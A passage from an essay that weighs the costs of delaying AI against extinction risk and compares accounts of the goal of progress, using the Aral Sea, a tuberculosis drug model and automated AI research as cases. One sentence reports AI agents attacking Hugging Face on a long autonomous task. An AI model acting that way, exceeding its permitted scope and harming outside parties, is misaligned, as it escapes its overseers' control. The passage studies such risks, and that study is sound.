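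In Jones's model, people who care more about the distant future accept less risk if AI brings only wealth, but more if it also halves the death rate. When he gives later years more weight, the cutoff for infinite wealth with $\gamma$ at 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. With the halved death rate, the cutoff rises from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation lives longer as well.

The 91 percent depends on the assumption that the only alternative to AI now is a death rate that never improves. If people could instead build the AI thirty years later, or find the cures without it, later generations would live longer either way, and speed would help only those who would otherwise die in the meantime.

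Jones acknowledges leaving out safety research and the option of waiting. Houlden (2024) added both in *'The AI Dilemma'*. After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, he found that some delay is best in some cases. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, because each individual faces the same risk. Many people think extinction is worse, and they should use lower cutoffs than his.

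### Whether waiting makes AI safer

All these sums depend on knowing how much a delay lowers the risk. If it doesn't lower the risk at all, as Barnett believes, people die for nothing during even a short delay. He thinks extinction through AI is very unlikely, and that engineers made aircraft, lifts and anaesthetics safe by putting them into use and fixing what went wrong. He thinks AI models have improved in the same way, and that by all available evidence they behave ethically in the vast majority of conversations.

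The history is right, but investigators can study the wreckage after an air crash, whereas an AI disaster might leave no one to investigate. One of Barnett's readers added that people find it harder to adapt to a technology when it changes very fast. If AI becomes safe because people learn from using it, each generation of models has to be in use long enough for them to learn from it. Barnett was also writing in January 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That incident shows that a model's good behavior in conversation is poor evidence of how it will behave on a long task by itself, though it doesn't prove that models are secretly plotting.

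Bostrom thinks the timing of a pause matters more than its length. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess how AGI will differ. Once it exists, they can test it and use it to help with their research, so he expects unusually fast gains in safety in the first weeks and months. He therefore recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully.

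Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. Like Aschenbrenner's similar plan for the United States, this depends on the winner of a race being willing to slow down, and Bostrom concedes that the lead is now only a few months. The plan also requires developers to recognise when AGI arrives and to have kept control of their systems until then.

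He is right, though, that a badly designed pause could do harm. It might come too early, and people might lose patience before the dangerous moment. It might push the work into secret military programmes, or require enforcement so strict that it leads towards a police state. Governments might never lift it, in which case nobody would get the cures. These are reasons to design a pause carefully and to decide in advance what would end it.

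Even a small delay has to save more of today's people than die waiting for the cures. If Anthropic's six-week postponement delays the cures by the same two to three days as dangerous capabilities, about 425,000 people would die in that time, on the generous assumption that AI would have prevented every death. To save more people than that, the postponement has to lower the risk of extinction by about one in 19,000. For people who put that risk at 10 percent or more, this would be a tiny improvement, and the postponement could plausibly achieve it if the six weeks are spent on good alignment and security work, but not if they are spent only waiting.

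## What an account of the goal of progress must specify

People have to decide what to count before they can work out how long to wait for a technology. Bostrom counted years of life, and Jones counted consumption as well. Someone who counted surviving species, or the number of people living under dictators, could use the same facts and arrive at a different date. A goal helps with such a decision only if people can use it to choose one course over another. "A better future" doesn't help, because people would say that about whichever course they favored.

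### Seven questions

From about 1960, Soviet planners diverted much of the water from the two Central Asian rivers that fed the Aral Sea, then the fourth-largest lake in the world, to irrigate cotton. The cotton harvest grew enormously, but by 2007 the sea had shrunk to about a tenth of its former size. Fishing boats lay stranded on the dry seabed, and the wind blew salt and pesticides from it into nearby towns.

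The planners knew that the sea would shrink. They had a goal, but they hadn't thought it through. Anyone who proposes a goal for progress should be able to answer these questions:

1. By what standard, other than the change itself, will things be better?
2. Whose good counts?
3. How will people share the gains and losses?
4. Who decides?
5. How much risk of irreversible harm is acceptable?
6. Why use this technology and not some other means?
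7. What result would show that the project had failed?

Soviet officials liked to talk of conquering nature. If conquering nature is progress, every canal succeeds on the day it opens, and nothing that happens later can count against it. Tonnes of cotton were a better standard, because a canal could fail to produce any, but this standard left out fishermen's wages and the lungs of children downwind. People who set a goal more often forget someone than argue that he doesn't matter, and forgetting him is harder if they have to list whose good counts.

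Even a complete list doesn't settle how to share the results. Suppose a project gives a million people in a city $100 each and costs ten thousand villagers $5,000 each. The total is

$$10^6 \times 100 - 10^4 \times 5{,}000 = 50 \text{ million dollars},$$

so the project looks worthwhile. Economists call this a potential improvement, because the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. But the villagers can't live on money that somebody could have paid them.

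Officials in Moscow made the decision about the Aral Sea, and the people who lived beside it could not vote them out or freely publish a complaint. This was unfair, and it also made the planning worse, because people who fish in a lake are the first to notice when something is wrong with it.

Refilling the Aral Sea takes far longer than switching a field from cotton to wheat, which a farmer can do the next year. A dam that Kazakhstan finished in 2005 has brought water and fish back to the small northern part, but most of the south is still desert. Planners who treat a permanent loss as just a large one tend to stop too late, because they assume they can repair the damage afterwards.

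Much of the diverted water leaked out of unlined canals or evaporated before it reached the cotton, so the planners could have grown much of the crop with less water. Someone can fully accept a goal and still think a project is a poor way to reach it.

Nobody had set a water level for the Aral Sea at which the river diversions would stop. Officials came to treat each year's shoreline as normal and kept measuring success by cotton production. The Manhattan Project also had no agreed reason to stop.

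### Whether progress needs a goal at all

Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, might have drawn a different lesson from the Aral Sea, since the planners had a goal and did the damage by pursuing it with unchecked power. Hayek thought that progress consists in discovering what people don't yet know, so nobody can predict where it will lead, and people's desires change along the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as writing that the advances of human reason "consist in finding out where it has been wrong". On this view, inventors can't say in advance what the goal of progress is.

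Hayek is right that nobody needs to describe where progress will end. But people still need to be able to judge whether what they find is good or bad, or they can't learn where they have been wrong. Answering the seven questions mostly helps them notice mistakes and stop making them, and it doesn't commit anybody to a final state of society.

Philip Kitcher also does without a destination, since he thinks of progress as "progress from" a problem rather than "progress to" a goal. On his account, our ancestors lived in small groups that could fall apart when members ignored one another's wishes. They learned to follow rules that gave weight to those wishes, and later societies refined the rules to deal with new conflicts. For Kitcher, a problem begins with a situation that somebody resents. To find a justified solution, he imagines a conversation among everyone affected, all fully informed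 and sympathetic to one another, and asks what they would all endorse.

Slaveholders resented abolition. Kitcher can set their complaint aside because people who sympathised with the slaves would not have made it. But he requires sympathy for everyone, which already settles whose good counts. That standard is attractive, but he depends on it to say whether abolition solved a problem or caused one.

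He also needs a way to compare problems. The Consilience Project points out that many of the gravest dangers people face come from attempts to solve other problems. Its example is nuclear weapons, which the Allies built to win a war. If he only counted problems, the one solved and the one created would cancel out.

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, makes the boldest case for progress without an end. Brain Pickings' *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) quotes his view that progress is unbounded and need not finish in catastrophe or some kind of completion. He thinks progress comes from looking for good explanations, which are hard to alter without spoiling them. The Greeks explained winter by the goddess Persephone's yearly stay in the underworld, but a story about another god would have done as well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a good explanation because it accounts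 for details such as why Australia has summer while Europe has winter.

Deutsch says that every solution brings new problems, which people can also solve if they stay free to criticise one another. Times Higher Education's review of *The Beginning of Infinity* describes how he contrasts Athens, where criticism flourished, with Sparta, where the authorities suppressed change.

Chemists designing a nerve gas also make guesses, test them and correct their errors, and their explanations may be excellent. Deutsch could reply that moral knowledge also grows by criticism, and that people in an open society would object to the gas. They would, but they would have to say what was wrong with it, and they couldn't call it an error if the gas killed as its designers intended.

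Deutsch comes closest to a standard in a dialogue in his book, where Socrates wonders whether the only moral imperative is never to destroy the means of correcting mistakes. This gives Deutsch a strong reason to avoid extinction, since an extinct humanity can't correct anything. But he also distrusts caution, because a society that stops learning may be unable to deal with the next plague or asteroid. Applying the standard therefore still requires someone to judge which danger is greater.

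People who want a standard don't have to agree on a complete one. Write $V_1, V_2, \dots, V_n$ for the standards that reasonable people hold. Then a change from $a$ to $b$ is progress on any of their views if

$$V_k(b) > V_k(a) \quad \text{for every } k.$$

The philosopher Dale Jamieson begins with clear cases of moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery and the reduction of poverty, which supporters of many moral theories can all explain. He concedes that his list may partly reflect the liberal culture of his own time. Where people's standards conflict, they can't rely on this kind of agreement and have to examine the standards themselves.

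### Five candidates

Tyler Cowen, an American economist, proposes two fixed commitments, sustainable economic growth and absolute human rights. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* presents a debate about his book *Stubborn Attachments*. Most policies help some people and harm others, and philosophers don't agree on how to weigh them. But Cowen thinks virtually everybody would be better off in a much richer society, as in Denmark today compared with Denmark in 1930, so people should choose whatever leads there. Small differences in growth matter because they compound. A country that grows two percentage points faster each year will, after 55.5 years, be about

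$$1.02^{55.5} \approx 3.0$$

times as rich as it would otherwise have been. Cowen gives future people's well-being much the same weight as our own. The philosopher Agnes Callard compares helping people that far away to buying a present for a teenager one last met as a toddler. Cowen's answer is to leave them good institutions, which should be useful whatever they turn out to want.

Cowen's measure of wealth is broader than the usual economic statistics because it accounts for leisure and environmental damage. A reviewer in the magazine Comment complains that the concept keeps changing as Cowen adds to it. This is a serious objection, because if anything good can count as wealth, growth becomes good by definition, as it did for Andreessen. Joshua Kim asks why Americans whose grandchildren will be much richer anyway shouldn't give up a little growth for better community colleges. Cowen replies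 that wise spending on education raises growth. That is often true, but it doesn't answer Kim's question when the spending makes things fairer and lowers growth.

The Cato Institute's *Stubborn Attachments*, also a review, asks who the "we" is that chooses growth. Suppose three citizens rank growth, leisure and clean air:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | Growth | Leisure | Clean air |
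| **Bob** | Leisure | Clean air | Growth |
| **Cara** | Clean air | Growth | Leisure |

Suppose three people rank growth, leisure and clean air. Two prefer growth to leisure, two prefer leisure to clean air, and two prefer clean air to growth, so the majority's preferences form a circle. Condorcet described such circles in 1785. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for combining rankings of three or more options violates at least one of a few modest conditions, such as that no single person decides everything. Groups can still make decisions, as towns do when they agree on budgets, but what "society wants" depends partly on the voting procedure, so someone who names a goal for society has to name a procedure too.

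In *Development as Freedom* (1999), the Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen treats development as the expansion of the freedoms people really have. Income and technology matter as means to these freedoms, but so do schools, hospitals and political rights. He mentions research suggesting that slaves in the American South often consumed as much as free farm workers, yet slaves still ran away.

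Sen also thinks that free people bring development about, and that they should therefore take part in deciding what it is for. So he refuses to fix a list of the most important freedoms and leaves the choice to public discussion. This protects people from experts like those who drained the Aral Sea, but it gives less help when freedoms conflict. For example, a model that anyone can download gives its users more freedom but may leave everyone else less safe. Sen's view implies that extinction would be a disaster, since the dead have no freedoms, but it doesn't specify how much risk of extinction people should accept.

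Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, cares most about the order in which technologies arrive. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he argues that delaying technology usually does great harm, but that AI is different enough to need unusual care. He wants inventors to speed up work on tools that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines and secure software. He calls this d/acc, where the d stands for "defensive" and also for "decentralised", because he doesn't want protection to depend on one powerful authority. He admires Switzerland, whose mountains helped it defend itself without an empire.

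A little over a year later, Buterin (2025) returned to the idea in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*. Bitcoinist quotes him as saying that "we can't just accelerate the good". He also wanted ways to slow down, and Coinlive describes two. The first would make people who build, supply or use AI legally liable for the harm it does. If that proved too weak, governments could set up a "soft pause", in which large AI chips would need new signatures from international bodies every week. These bodies could withhold their signatures to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. This would give them a lot of power, which is in tension with Buterin's support for decentralisation, though he would require several of them to agree and would make it impossible to switch off one country's chips alone.

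Defence can't be the whole goal either, because people can defend a prison as well as a hospital. Buterin also values freedom, which supplies part of what is missing. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom.

Toby Ord and William MacAskill would rather delay choosing a final goal. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction, then spend a long time thinking about what kind of future would be best, and only then commit to one. MacAskill makes a similar argument in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Both fear that one generation will make its mistakes permanent, as slave-owning societies might have done if they had been able to.

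An invented example shows why they want to wait. Suppose humanity has to choose between two permanent futures, one worth 100 and the other worth nothing, and nobody can tell which is which. Choosing now is worth 50 on average. If a century of thought raised the chance of choosing well to 80 percent and cost 10 in benefits missed, waiting would be worth

$$0.8 \times 100 - 10 = 70.$$

Waiting would be a mistake if people learned little from it, or if it mainly harmed those who died in the meantime. Waiting also requires someone to stop impatient people from deciding for everyone. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, because people may have to lock in some institutions to keep everything else open. Whoever ran those institutions would have much influence over what humanity concluded.

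The last candidate is human dignity, the theme of Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching), published in May 2026. The Vatican's summary, *Magnifica Humanitas*, calls dignity "the criterion to orient technical progress". This is the worth that every human being has just by being human, whatever their abilities or health. Immanuel Kant distinguished it from price, since a thing with a price can be exchanged for something of equal value but a person can't. Someone who takes this seriously will not treat one person as disposable, however much others would benefit.

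Dignity is more useful for ruling out options than for ranking the rest. If two patients need a hospital's only ventilator, the hospital has to choose between people of equal dignity. It will probably compare their chances of survival, which means considering results. Catholic social teaching, the encyclical's tradition, does add that the poor come first and that people should make decisions as locally as they reasonably can.

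| | Cowen | Sen | Buterin | Ord and MacAskill | Leo XIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | Lasting growth, broadly measured | What people are really free to do and be | Safety without central control | Survival with options open | Human dignity |
| **Whose good** | Present and future people | Each person's own freedoms | People exposed to attack or domination | Everyone who may ever live | Every human being |
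| **Sharing** | Growth first, within rights | Look at each person, not the total | Spread power widely | Mostly left to later reflection | The poor first |
| **Who decides** | Largely markets and existing governments | The public, through discussion | Many people and bodies | Humanity, after long thought | Those affected, as locally as possible |
| **Irreversible risk** | Growth must be sustainable | No set limit | Build defences and a way to pause | Avoid it above almost everything | Never treat people as expendable |
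| **Choice of means** | Whatever adds most to lasting growth | Whatever removes the real obstacle | Tools that defend more than they attack | Steps people can undo | Tools that serve people |
| **Failure** | Gains that fade | Richer people who are no freer | Attackers or rulers gain the upper hand | A permanent mistake | People used as mere means |

Some of these entries are inferred from what each of the five values. None of the five gives a figure for how much risk is too much.

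### An AI tool for one disease

Suppose a laboratory trains an AI model to design a drug for strains of tuberculosis that resist the usual antibiotics. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, most of them in poorer countries.

All five views support this project. Cowen can support it because healthy people produce more, and Sen because they can do more of what they want. Buterin would class a treatment as defensive. Ord and MacAskill have no reason to object, because doctors can stop prescribing a drug that turns out badly. Catholic teaching puts the sick poor first. So the project's supporters don't need to settle which account of progress is right.

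A laboratory developing a tuberculosis drug still needs to ask whether a new drug is the best way to save patients and who would benefit from it. Most tuberculosis is already curable with several months of cheap antibiotics, and many patients die because nobody diagnoses them or because they can't get to a clinic often enough. Money for clinics might save more of them than a new drug would. If the laboratory does make the drug, who benefits will depend on its price. The laboratory could also say in advance that it will count the project as a failure if deaths among treated patients haven't fallen within five years.

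The model may be more dangerous than the drug. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who design medicines with AI, reported that they had reversed their program to look for poisonous molecules. In under six hours it produced about 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. Making them would still have been difficult and often illegal. But Buterin's question of whether a tool helps defenders more than attackers also applies here, and the laboratory can partly determine the answer by restricting who may use the program.

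### The automation of AI research

Frontier developers also want AI systems to take over AI research. This would produce more capable AI, but nobody can say which patients that would cure. The AI might cure tuberculosis, design weapons, or both, so the developer has to say what the capability is for and who will control it.

Growth is the strongest reason to build AI, since automated research might raise it more than any earlier invention did. Cowen has argued for pressing on with AI, partly because he doubts that anyone can predict how it will turn out. But if future people count as much as we do, losing them would be as bad as enriching them would be good, and growth that ends in extinction isn't sustainable. Cowen says his book's weakest point is the fear that improvements will prove temporary.

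His view also leaves open whether the growth has to be for people. Eli Dourado, who defends him in the same debate, asks whether humanity is "just the substrate" for more advanced artificial life, and sounds mainly curious about the answer. An economy run by machines for machines could grow very quickly, but by Sen's standard or Leo's it would be a failure if people had no say in it.

Sen's approach could favour automation because it might end some illnesses, but it counts heavily against how companies are pursuing it, because a few thousand employees are making a choice that could affect what everyone else is free to do, with little public discussion. Buterin's concern is that speeding up research in general helps attackers as well as defenders. He could more easily support automating the work of finding and fixing software flaws first, then automating other research once someone can pause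 it.

Ord and MacAskill have the most reason to wait. If AI improved itself within months, whoever controlled it might decide the future before anybody else had thought about it, and if nobody controlled it, people would have no further chance to reflect. A supporter of automation could answer that better AI would help people reflect. AI advisers may do so, but people can consult them without letting them design their successors.

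On the dignity view, the possible cures don't entitle a company to treat the people it endangers as an acceptable loss. Some risk must be permissible, since even ambulances sometimes hit pedestrians, but a developer has to be able to justify the risk to each person who bears it, including those who would gain very little if all went well.

The five views therefore differ more about what should come before automated AI research than about whether it could be good. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project wants to slow the research so that the world is ready for superintelligence when it comes. For Cowen, "ready" might mean that institutions are stable enough to keep the gains. Buterin would look for working defences and a tested way to pause. Sen would look for a public that had discussed the matter and could still change its mind. Ord and MacAskill would want good evidence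 that nobody, human or machine, could make the outcome permanent. Leo would require people to remain responsible for decisions about other people's lives. Some of these conditions would be harder to check than others. It might take years to find out whether a public discussion had changed anything, whereas a pause switch could be tested in an afternoon.
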